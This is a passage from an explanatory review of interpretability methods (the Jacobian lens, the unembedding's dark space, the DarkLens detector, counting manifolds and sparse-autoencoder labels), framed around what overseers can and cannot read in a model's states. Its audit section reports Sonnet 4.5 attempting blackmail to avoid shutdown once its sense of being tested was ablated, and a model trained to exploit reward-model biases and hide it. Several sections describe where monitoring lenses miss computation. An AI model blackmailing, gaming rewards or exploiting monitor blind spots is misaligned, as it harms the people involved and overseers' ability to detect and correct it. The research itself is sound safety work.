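Swapping the remainder can lead later layers to work out the new concept and write it into the J-space. The last row shows the results when this route is blocked by holding the concept's J-space content at its original values. Success on the two-hop questions fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's influence on the answer had passed through the J-space.

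The naming result partly follows from the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The comparison also uses pushes of equal size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so the J-space part would have a much weaker push at its natural size. The two-hop result is stronger evidence because the model never says the hidden concept. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6.

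Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the spider vector contains a bit of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If that were so, both swaps should work at the same depth. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive.

The swaps also fail often. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in prompts that asked sixteen things about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, answers about countries changed as predicted in 42 of 48 trials, and answers about number words in none of 48. An overseer who relied on the lens would miss small numbers, either because the model handles them outside the J-space or because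 its directions for them do not match those of the number tokens.

### Share of variance and share of computation

The 10% figure is a share of variance, which measures how large a component of the state is, so it doesn't show that 90% of a model's thinking is unreadable. Later layers may respond strongly to a small component and hardly at all to a large one. Suppose a state has two independent numbers, a with variance 1 and b with variance 15, and a later layer computes 10a + 0.1b. Then a holds about 6% of the state's variance but accounts for more than 99.8% of the variance in the result. If another layer computes 0.1a + 10b, b accounts for nearly all of the variance in that result, so how much a contributes depends on which computation is being measured.

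In Claude's middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They do not give the outputs of individual neurons this extra amplification.

The swap results cover only tasks with a nameable step in the middle, so they don't show that nearly all of the computation runs through words. When Gurnee and colleagues traced how Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, most of the influence on the answer flowed through parts of the model's state that the lens could not name. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, but little of the arithmetic that connects them. It did show "doubled" between 21 and 42, and replacing this with "tripled" changed the answer to 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there.

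### What the model does without it

Some tasks bypass the J-space even when the relevant word is visible there. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages. In the Spanish example, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages.

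The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but it affected the answer in only two of them. The explainer *J-Space* interprets this as two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning. An overseer cannot tell from the lens output which route the model is using.

In the line-wrapping experiment, Claude continued passages with lines of even width, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. Across eleven passages, it broke its lines at about the right place, while essentially no numbers appeared in the lens. In one passage, the researchers swapped any count in the forties for one in the sixties, and the line breaks did not move.

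When they asked for the length of a line in that passage, the model answered "46", and the lens now showed numbers at twenty positions. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the lens showed numbers at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". So the model had the information all along, but the lens could read it as words only when a question required it. Other methods can read the geometry of the line-wrapping count, which the next section describes.

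The lens can also show a word when the model's representation of the text has barely changed. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. Across this and three similar tasks, the name of the imagined property typically rose by several standard deviations in the lens. A linear probe for that property, with its J-space part removed, moved by about one standard deviation or less, compared with three to six for text that really had the property. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A reader of the lens could mistake an instruction for a belief, or miss a property that the model was using.

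### Removing it across fourteen tasks

To test more generally what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that it could still say its answer. They used light, medium and heavy ablations, with the heavier ones covering more layers.

Five tasks were almost unaffected even by heavy ablation:

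- multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test
- picking the odd one out
- extracting answers from a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

On seven other tasks, Sonnet 4.5 dropped well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the researchers had left intact. These tasks were two-hop questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia, translation, summarization and writing sonnets. Two-hop accuracy fell to near zero under heavy ablation. The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems in two formats. The model did much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could use the intermediate results it had written down.

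Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a divide between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The results also fit a simpler divide. All five robust tasks let the model choose a label, an option or a piece of the given text, while the seven fragile tasks require it to produce something new. Trivia questions are among the fragile tasks even though they often need only a single step of recall, which fits the first interpretation poorly. Sparing the most likely next tokens weakens the simpler explanation but does not rule it out, because words the model will need later can still be ablated.

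The researchers removed ten vectors at each position, where about 25 were typically active, so a task the model could still do may have used some of the remaining vectors. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, nevertheless describes the experiment as deleting the J-space entirely.

### Looking for misbehavior

Gurnee and colleagues then used the lens in alignment audits, which test a model for deceptive or harmful tendencies. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant, and the scenario reveals that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted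 blackmail in 13 runs, and its output described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. Nanda considers the evidence confounded, because the edit, like steering, also changes what the model writes. Nanda still expects some real effect, since the model attempted no blackmail even in the runs where it had not mentioned a test. In most of the altered runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds.

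Another audit used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. On ordinary requests, such as a recipe for banana bread, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words at the start of the reply. They never appeared in a comparison model without this training. In both cases where the J-lens found these words, the logit lens showed neither. Nanda was very impressed by this result, but warns that training a model to have one narrow trait can leave it representing that trait all the time. A goal that arose by accident might be much harder to detect.

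Gurnee and colleagues also gave lens readings to an automated auditor, which had to judge eighteen claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. On four transcripts it did about as well as an auditor that used an activation verbalizer, which describes states in sentences. On a transcript about gaming a reward it scored 4.5 out of 10, while the other auditor scored 10. The lens readings included the words "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the auditor could not tell from them what the model had concluded. The comparison favors the verbalizer, since the correct answers came from a study that had used one.

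Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. Line wrapping shows that a practiced skill can run without the J-space, and they warn that misbehavior might too, once training has reinforced it enough. In all their successful audits, the model was responding to a situation or had a trait that shows up as words. None tests a harmful habit that has become automatic, the case where their results give the most reason to expect the lens to fail.

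### Words that the lens does not have

The J-lens fixes mismatched coordinates, but it still has only one vector per token. In the blackmail scenario it showed "black", and the reader had to guess the rest. On two-hop questions whose hidden concept takes several tokens to write, its success fell sharply as the concept grew longer.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". They chose about 12,700 common words, had Claude write passages that each lead up to one of them, and averaged the model's states at the point where the word would come. They then adjusted for how states vary in general, which gave them one direction per word, however many tokens the word takes. This lens could read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. When the model was asked about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one in its state changed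 the answer from "Russian" to "German". But someone has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

Even with longer words, the readout is still a list that doesn't show how the words relate to each other, so a model that plans to deceive a user could produce much the same list as one that suspects the user of deceiving it. At some positions, the top words make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these words are noise, concepts without a single token, or real content that people fail to recognize, and they have not measured how often such words appear. So an overseer who finds an unreadable position cannot tell whether anything is hidden there.

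### Trying it on other models

Nanda accepts the paper's main scientific claim, that models keep intermediate results in some shared working memory, and sees the J-space as an approximation of that memory. Nanda expects the lens to be good for suggesting explanations of strange behavior but less good for confirming them, and expects it to produce many false positives. Nanda thinks it is worth building for Google's Gemini models.

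Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens averaged over 25 passages. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but swapping a concept had only a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes or a weaker model.

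On two-hop questions, swapping the hidden concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. The vector for "France" could therefore work in Qwen because it resembles the one for "Paris", an explanation that Anthropic's timing result ruled out for Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could manage were too easy to separate the hidden concept's effect from the answer's. Nanda describes the core claims as replicated. That seems fair for the claim that the lens finds meaningful content, but the evidence that hidden steps drive the answer still comes mainly from Claude.

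The Qwen work also illustrates how much the lens depends on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing the state away from them made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, though removing them from it had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and suspects that English-centered models have the same internal state. If so, the lens can't name it in those models because their vocabularies have no such token.

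A replication on GPT-2 seems to contradict the paper. A self-described beginner computed J-lenses for the small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) versions of the model and compared them with the logit lens on 60 prompts, measuring how highly each lens ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer it did slightly better, with a rank of 220 against 221. Using five times as many passages did not help.

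But the J-lens is not meant to match the next token. In Claude, too, it matched the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens did at most layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call "a feature rather than a defect". A lens scores worse on this measure when it shows a hidden step, such as "spider" when the next token is "8". Empty readings can also score well. When the replicator kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers by producing commas, spaces and other filler regardless of the text.

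A second GPT-2 test scored the tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to what the lens is meant to capture. The J-lens again did much worse than the logit lens, and in the small model it gave those tokens thousands of times less probability. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, and it may mean that the J-lens captures little in models of this size. Still, the lens estimates what a state would make the model more likely to say across many contexts, while most of the words that come next in a text depend on grammar and local phrasing.

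Neither test looked for a concept absent from both the prompt and the output, or swapped one concept for another. The GPT-2 results therefore leave Anthropic's central claim untested in small models. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether such models have a J-space. To find out, researchers would first need two-hop questions that a model as weak as GPT-2 can answer.

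## Computation in directions the output layer barely reads

The unembedding matrix W_U responds strongly to some directions in the residual stream and hardly at all to others. To rank them, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W_U = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the stream, each u is a pattern of scores across the vocabulary, and both have length one. The v's are at right angles to one another. The singular value σ is the factor by which W_U scales a movement along v when converting it into scores. Adding a·v to the normalized final state therefore changes the logits by a·σ·u. No entry of u can exceed one in magnitude, so no logit changes by more than |a|·σ. When σ is tiny, even a fairly large step along v barely changes any logit.

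The dark space consists of the directions with the smallest singular values, usually the lowest 5%, which is 205 directions in a stream 4,096 numbers wide. Xu found that small movements in these directions can still decide between close candidates. Before ranking the directions, Xu removes any shift that all the logits share, since the softmax ignores it, and builds the final normalization's weights into the matrix. Decomposing the plain W_U may therefore give a somewhat different lowest 5%.

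### Attention sinks and confidence

Kuleshova and colleagues credit the concept of the dark space to Nicola Cancedda, who found in 2024 that the state at the first token of a text lies almost entirely within it. That token usually serves as an attention sink. Each attention head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens available to it, so when none of them is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and much of it goes to the first token. Because that token's state is in the dark space, it can absorb the weight without disturbing the token scores. Cancedda suggested that this was the main purpose of the dark space. Sinks may do more than absorb spare attention. According to *Attention Sinks*, they also form at later tokens such as punctuation marks, where they attract attention from a run of tokens and add a common direction to those tokens' states.

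*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports another use for these directions. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, a few neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful. They write almost entirely into the last dozen or so of the stream's 768 directions, where the singular values drop to nearly zero.

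The neurons affect the output through the rescaling in the final normalization. The toy model has the rows cat = (1, 0, 0.01) and dog = (0, 1, 0.01). If an added step rescales every state to length 4, the state (1, 0, 0) becomes (4, 0, 0), and "cat" gets a probability of 98%. If a neuron first adds 2 to the third number, the state (1, 0, 2) becomes about (1.8, 0, 3.6), and the probability of "cat" drops to 86%, although the ranking stays the same.

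To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average, first letting the normalization adjust and then holding its scale fixed. Fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for six "entropy neurons" but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When a text repeats itself, the neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which makes its predictions worse when they are correct and better when they are wrong. An overseer who reads only a ranked list of words would not notice this drop in confidence, because the order hardly changes.

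### Scrambling the dark part of a state

If the dark space were used only for attention sinks and confidence, scrambling it at later tokens should not affect the information a model extracts from a text. Kuleshova and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving the first token unchanged in every test.

The researchers first tested copying on 128 sequences, each made of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. Models normally copy such sequences almost perfectly. The researchers replaced the dark part of each state with the dark part from the same position in another sequence, over four consecutive layers at a time, then restored the state's original length. Qwen's copying accuracy fell nearly to zero when the four layers started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20, while Llama's fell less.

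The control for general damage swapped a block of directions from the middle of the singular-value ranking. For each group of layers, the block was just large enough to make ordinary Wikipedia text as much harder to predict as the dark swap did. In one group this took 3,690 of Qwen's 4,096 directions. Qwen still copied well after the control swap. Llama's accuracy also fell less than it did after the dark swap, although in layers 24–27 the control swap lowered the probability of the repeated tokens more than the dark swap did.

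A second experiment used passages that contradict facts the model had learned. One altered passage states that Gyanendra of Nepal played Crocodile Dundee, while the model's own answer is Paul Hogan. The researchers counted how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than its own. For comparison, they asked yes/no questions without a passage, such as "Is the city of Tokyo in Japan?" Real texts differ in length, so this time they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of a single text. The results below are for layers 20–23, with a control matched in the same way.

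| Share of items with the expected answer preferred | No change | Control shuffled | Dark part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: answer in passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen: answer in passage (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen: stored facts, three sets | 0.95–1.00 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Llama: answer in passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama: answer in passage (ConflictQA) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
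| Llama: stored facts, three sets | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

In Qwen, the control of shuffling the middle directions damaged the stored facts but mostly preserved the use of the passage. The stored facts therefore didn't survive the dark-space shuffle merely because a short question without a passage gives a shuffle little to scramble. In Llama, the control damaged nothing, so that explanation remains possible, and the effect on ConflictQA is small anyway. The dark space therefore matters for using context in both models, but how much seems to vary a lot.

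In Qwen, shuffling only the lowest 64 directions reduced the NQ-Swap figure from 0.88 to 0.63, and shuffling only the lowest 32 reduced it to 0.76. Strengthening the dark part relative to the rest made both models follow the passage more often, and weakening it made them follow it less often. In Llama, the gain peaked when the dark part was strengthened by about 20% and then declined, perhaps because larger edits produce states that the model never normally reaches.

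The shuffle made the models' stored answers more probable, but it also raised the probability of irrelevant answers, found neither in the passage nor in the model's memory, by almost the same amount. So the dark part seems to help a model use its context rather than hold back its memory. Kuleshova and colleagues do not know how, but they suspect that it steers attention heads. If so, the dark part might contain only something like a location to attend to, while the name "Gyanendra" is in directions that W_U reads well. A vocabulary readout could then show the name but not why the model chose it over "Paul Hogan".

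### A detector that measures the dark part

Kuleshova and colleagues use this finding to detect when a model's answer is unfaithful to the document it is supposed to rely on. Their Dark Matter Ratio (DMR) is the length of a state's dark part divided by the length of the whole state:

DMR(h) = ‖dark part of h‖ / ‖h‖

A low ratio suggests that the model is paying little attention to the document. Their detector, DarkLens, combines the ratio with a measure of how far the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, change the logit lens's prediction:

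score = α · (total change made by feed-forward blocks) − β · DMR

It averages the score over all tokens of the answer. A high score means the model probably relied on its memory instead of the document.

Across six models of 4 to 13 billion parameters and three benchmarks, DarkLens ranked a random unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one 58% to 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. It came first or tied for first in ten of twelve comparisons, though its lead was often smaller than the variation between data splits. On questions about retrieved documents it scored 71–77%, a modest gain over the 67–75% of a simple baseline that uses the model's output probabilities. The better evidence that the dark space matters is that replacing it with an equal number of middle directions reduced the ratio's performance to 50–57%.

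DarkLens appeals to overseers because nobody has to put the dark part of the model's computation into words. But it only estimates how much the model relies on a document, not what the model took from it. If the document is wrong and the model repeats it faithfully, the score will still be reassuring. The method also needs access to internal states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

### When the right count does not reach the digits

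A model can also compute an answer without outputting it, because the output layer's vectors for the relevant tokens don't pick it up. Many open models count poorly when they have to answer immediately. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, ICML 2026) traced single-digit counts through such models. A linear probe could recover the correct count all the way to the last layer, but the directions encoding it were at right angles to W_U's vectors for the digit tokens. Correcting W_U changed only about 0.001% of the parameters and raised accuracy by up to 80% across six models.

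*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) examines the same failure in more detail. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to count things in a passage, such as cats, and choose among the digits 1 to 9. It was right 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, but a linear probe on its internal state, rounded to the nearest digit, was right 98.7% of the time. On a related set of prompts, the logit lens ranked the correct number first among 1 to 20 only 42% of the time, even at the best layer. An overseer relying on the logit lens would usually conclude that the model had miscounted.

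Garcia measured the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the number tokens, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.016, close to the 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token the model was about to output reached 0.115. But a probe's weights give the direction that best distinguishes counts, which may not be the direction in which the state moves as the count rises. Two methods that measure this movement more closely gave 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random figure. So the count may affect the digits' scores slightly, but far less than it would need to.

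Garcia's explanation is that digits in training text mostly appear in places like dates and lists, so training rarely rewards linking counts to digit tokens. Fine-tuning the digit vectors on counting brought them closer to the count direction, but fine-tuning them on arithmetic didn't.

W_U may not be the only cause. When Garcia retrained only the nine digit vectors, accuracy rose to 60.7% if the model had to pick a digit, but was 0% if it could write anything, because spaces, line breaks and other tokens outscored the digits. A small adjustment to the attention weights instead gave 83% accuracy in free writing, without changing how early layers encode the count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also describes the failure as one of routing, meaning that earlier layers do not pass the count on in a usable form. The studies agree that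 the model encodes the count but differ on where it gets lost.

Being at right angles to nine digit vectors also doesn't put a direction in the dark space. Qwen3-8B has about 152,000 tokens, and the direction may strongly affect the scores of some of the others.

### Quantities stored on curves

Looking for a quantity along a single direction can be a mistake. A clock face, for example, represents the hour as a point on a circle, so it needs two numbers, a horizontal position and a height. Adding three hours is always a quarter turn, which makes addition easy. But neither number identifies the hour by itself, since 2 o'clock and 10 o'clock are at the same height.

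*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the number of characters in the current line in a similar way, which it uses for line wrapping. The researchers averaged the model's early-layer states for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within them the counts lie along a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. Ten features from a learned dictionary cover overlapping stretches of the curve. One, for example, is active at around 35–55 characters and another at around 45–65. A linear probe also fits the counts very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), so a researcher who used only the probe would have thought that the model stored the count along a straight line.

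A curve avoids using up too much of the stream, as giving each of 150 counts its own direction would, while still keeping nearby counts distinct enough, which a single line would not. The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate the count curve to line up with a similar curve for the line width, shifted by a set amount. The two then match most closely when the line has a certain number of characters left, and several heads with different shifts together give a precise estimate of that number.

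The model uses this curve. Removing its main dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Changing the state's position on the curve to match a different count, within the six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line, whereas the J-space swap in a later Claude model did not. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* reports features with similar hill-shaped responses in open models. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a small transformer became good at predicting line breaks as such a curve formed. Removing the count dimensions had no effect early in training, but the model came to depend on them as the curve developed.

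A list of top tokens is a poor description of a point on a curve. Each token's score measures the state along one direction, so the correct number ranks first only if the number tokens happen to follow the same curve. Even then, neighboring numbers would score almost as high, which may be why the J-lens showed 39, 41 and 43 along with "forty". Fitting a long curve into six dimensions also makes it ripple. Counts that are moderately far apart point in partly opposite directions, but counts still farther apart become somewhat similar again, so the list might include a number that is far off. The model also bases its decision on how the count compares with the line width, and often no single token expresses that comparison ("seven characters left" takes several).

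### Outside the J-space is not the same as dark

Being dark and lying outside the J-space are different properties, and a state can have either one without the other. In the toy model in which later layers swap the first and third numbers, the state (0, 0, 1) is almost entirely dark, because W_U gives "cat" and "dog" a score of only 0.01 each. But it is also almost entirely inside the J-space, because the swap will turn it into "cat", and it nearly coincides with the Jacobian-lens vector for "cat", (0.01, 0, 1). The state (1, 0, 0) is not dark, because W_U applied directly gives "cat" a score of 1. It is almost entirely outside the J-space, because the swap will move its content to the third number, which the final readout barely registers.

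The dark space is a linear subspace that depends only on W_U and the cutoff researchers choose, so it is the same at every layer. The J-space contains only combinations of a few vectors, so it is not a linear subspace, and it changes from layer to layer because it depends on what later layers do to a state.

These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be added or exchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude's J-space holds at most 10% of the variance. The 5% in the definition of the dark space is a share of the directions, and does not measure how much of a state lies along them. Kuleshova and colleagues found that in the last layer the dark part makes up 58% of the state's length in Llama and 77% in Qwen. Variance scales with squared length, so these would be roughly 34% and 59% of the variance. The dark part is large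 enough that even its weakly read directions together contribute 25% of the length of Llama's logit vector and 11% of Qwen's.

Kuleshova and colleagues did not measure the J-space of either model, so a Jacobian lens fitted to Qwen3-8B might translate some of what their shuffle scrambled into words. Applying one to the dark part at layers 20–23 would test this directly.

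## How sparse-autoencoder features get their labels

The lenses start from the vocabulary and look for its tokens in a model's states. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions that recur in the states, without using any tokens, and the directions get labels afterward. An SAE can therefore find features that match no token, such as those that track the length of a line. An overseer depends on the labeling to tell what such a feature is for.

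### Training without a vocabulary

Researchers record a model's states at one layer while it reads a large amount of text, and train the SAE on them. The SAE converts each state h into a long list of numbers f, then tries to rebuild the state from the list. *LangFIR* (2026), which uses SAEs to control the language a model writes in, gives the two steps as:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

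ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the residual stream. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize a loss with two parts, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes as:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty for using many features at once. Some SAEs instead penalize the sum of the feature activations, keep only the K largest, or zero any activation below a learned threshold.

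Suppose a model's state is often (3, 4). An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly using two features. An SAE with the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only one, with an activation of 5, so its loss is lower by λ. Training therefore favors directions that recur, whether or not they mean anything to people. The loss doesn't refer to words or to the unembedding matrix, W_U, and training produces a numbered list of features. *Steering LLMs?* treats these features as linear probes without known labels.

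### Two ways to write a label

Most labels come from the texts that activate a feature. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record where the feature is active, and pick a few passages, mostly those with the highest activations. They show these to another language model, the explainer, and ask it to describe the feature. The description is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). One such label is "mentions being surprised or shocked".

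Labels can also come from what a feature makes the model say. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of doing this. The simpler one, projection, treats the feature's direction v as if it were a final state:

scores = W_U norm(v)

One method applies the logit lens to a feature and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, from which it writes a label. The other method, amplification, runs 32 random snippets of text through the model twice, the second time with the feature held at a high value. The explainer then sees the tokens whose logits changed most.

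Projection fails in the same three ways as the logit lens. It produces a meaningless list of tokens if W_U barely responds to the feature's direction, or if later layers would first move the feature's content into other coordinates. A concept without its own token appears as fragments, which the explainer may be able to piece together. Amplification handles the change of coordinates better because the feature's effect passes through the real later layers. But it averages over random snippets, so it can miss an effect that occurs only in particular contexts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that both methods may work poorly for features that people don't naturally express in words, such as a token's position.

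Text-based labels don't use W_U, so weakly read directions and mismatched coordinates cannot affect them. The labels are phrases, so it also matters little if no single token fits the feature. But the explainer has to notice the pattern. A feature that is active 35 to 55 characters into a line fires on passages related only by that position, and an explainer could easily settle on a topic they happen to share. Text-based labels also describe only what activates a feature, not what the feature then does.

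### A feature with two labels

Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. An explainer given only those sentences would label it something like "business competition". But when active, the feature promotes the concept of war, so an explainer given only the output tokens would label it "war". Together, the labels suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

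Either label alone could mislead an overseer. Someone searching for violent content would find the feature labeled "war" and raise a false alarm, while someone who read the label "business competition" would not expect the feature to push the model toward military language.

The researchers also compared the text-based and projection labels of 100 features from Google's Gemma-2 2B, using labels that had passed tests of both input and output. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. For another 23%, the projection label was a more general version of the text-based one. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One of these features had a text-based label about notable places, organizations and events, and a projection label about self-reflection, purpose and identity.

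### How researchers score a label

The oldest test is simulation. A language model uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token of a new text, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use versions that take less. In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activated the feature.

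These methods all test what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues test both what activates a feature and what effect it has. In their input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more, on average, than the other five. It fails if none of the ten activates the feature, so pass rates can be well below 50%.

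In their output test, the researchers hold the feature at several unusual values while the model continues prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two random features, and a judge model picks which of the three sets of texts fits the label. A judge guessing at random would be right 33% of the time.

| Labels that passed (%) | From texts | From projection | From amplification | All three combined |
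|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 residual stream, input test | 57 | 50 | 45 | 67 |
| Gemma-2 residual stream, output test | 49 | 57 | 55 | 65 |
| Gemma-2 feed-forward blocks, input test | 50 | 21 | 22 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 feed-forward blocks, output test | 35 | 37 | 40 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1 residual stream, input test | 30 | 18 | 21 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1 residual stream, output test | 72 | 64 | 72 | 71 |

In the last column, the explainer saw the passages and both token lists together. The margins of error are 2 to 3 points.

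Text-based labels described inputs best in every case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that output-based labels did better on the output test across all models, but in this table that holds only for Gemma. On Llama's residual stream, text-based labels matched amplification and beat projection. The gap was clearer for individual neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1, where text-based labels passed the input test 86% of the time but the output test only 37% of the time, against 46% for projection. A label can therefore predict very well when a unit will fire but predict its effect barely better than a guess would. Combining the sources helped for Gemma's features, but about a third of the residual-stream labels still failed each test.

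Projection did worse on the output test in early layers than in later ones, as one would expect if early features use different coordinates. *From Input to Output* (2026), which uses an AI agent to describe both what activates a feature and what it promotes, also finds that the projected tokens in early layers often resemble the ones that activated the feature, so a supposed output label may just repeat the input. Its output score distinguishes the error of leaving out tokens that the feature promotes from the error of including tokens that it suppresses. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) extends projection to include a feature's indirect effects through later parts of the model. This gives coherent sets of tokens for some features that the logit lens cannot interpret, so at least some features were unreadable because of the logit lens's limitations.

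The result of a steering test also depends on the strength of the steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of its top passages. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer 87.5% of the time when asked about its identity. A moderate boost to the feature made the model sound like a contemplative philosopher, and twice that boost eliminated the disclaimers, although the label would lead one to expect more of them. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but a similar switch in a small Gemma model was clean. A planned search through 50 of Qwen's features found no other coherent switch, so it is unclear how common they are. Even so, a test at one strength can support a label that fails at another.

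### Features with no clear output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which directly influence the tokens it writes. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the paper found that a feature rarely scores high as both.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) estimated how many features promote a recognizable group of tokens. They projected each feature through the unembedding matrix W_U and checked whether its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and whether its scores concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last.

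These percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, but the pattern across layers hardly changed with different cutoffs. The spelling requirement may exclude a feature that promotes related words with different spellings, such as "cat", "horse" and "whale". Removing a feature that passed changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features that failed.

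Many features affect the model's attention, but a list of promoted tokens doesn't show this effect. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next layer to find features that should strongly influence what a position attends to, or how much attention it receives. In the median case, removing these features changed the predicted attention at least nine times as much as removing comparable features. In Gemma, features without a clear group of promoted tokens were more involved in attention at most layers. An overseer who discarded them as meaningless would miss how the model selects the information it uses.

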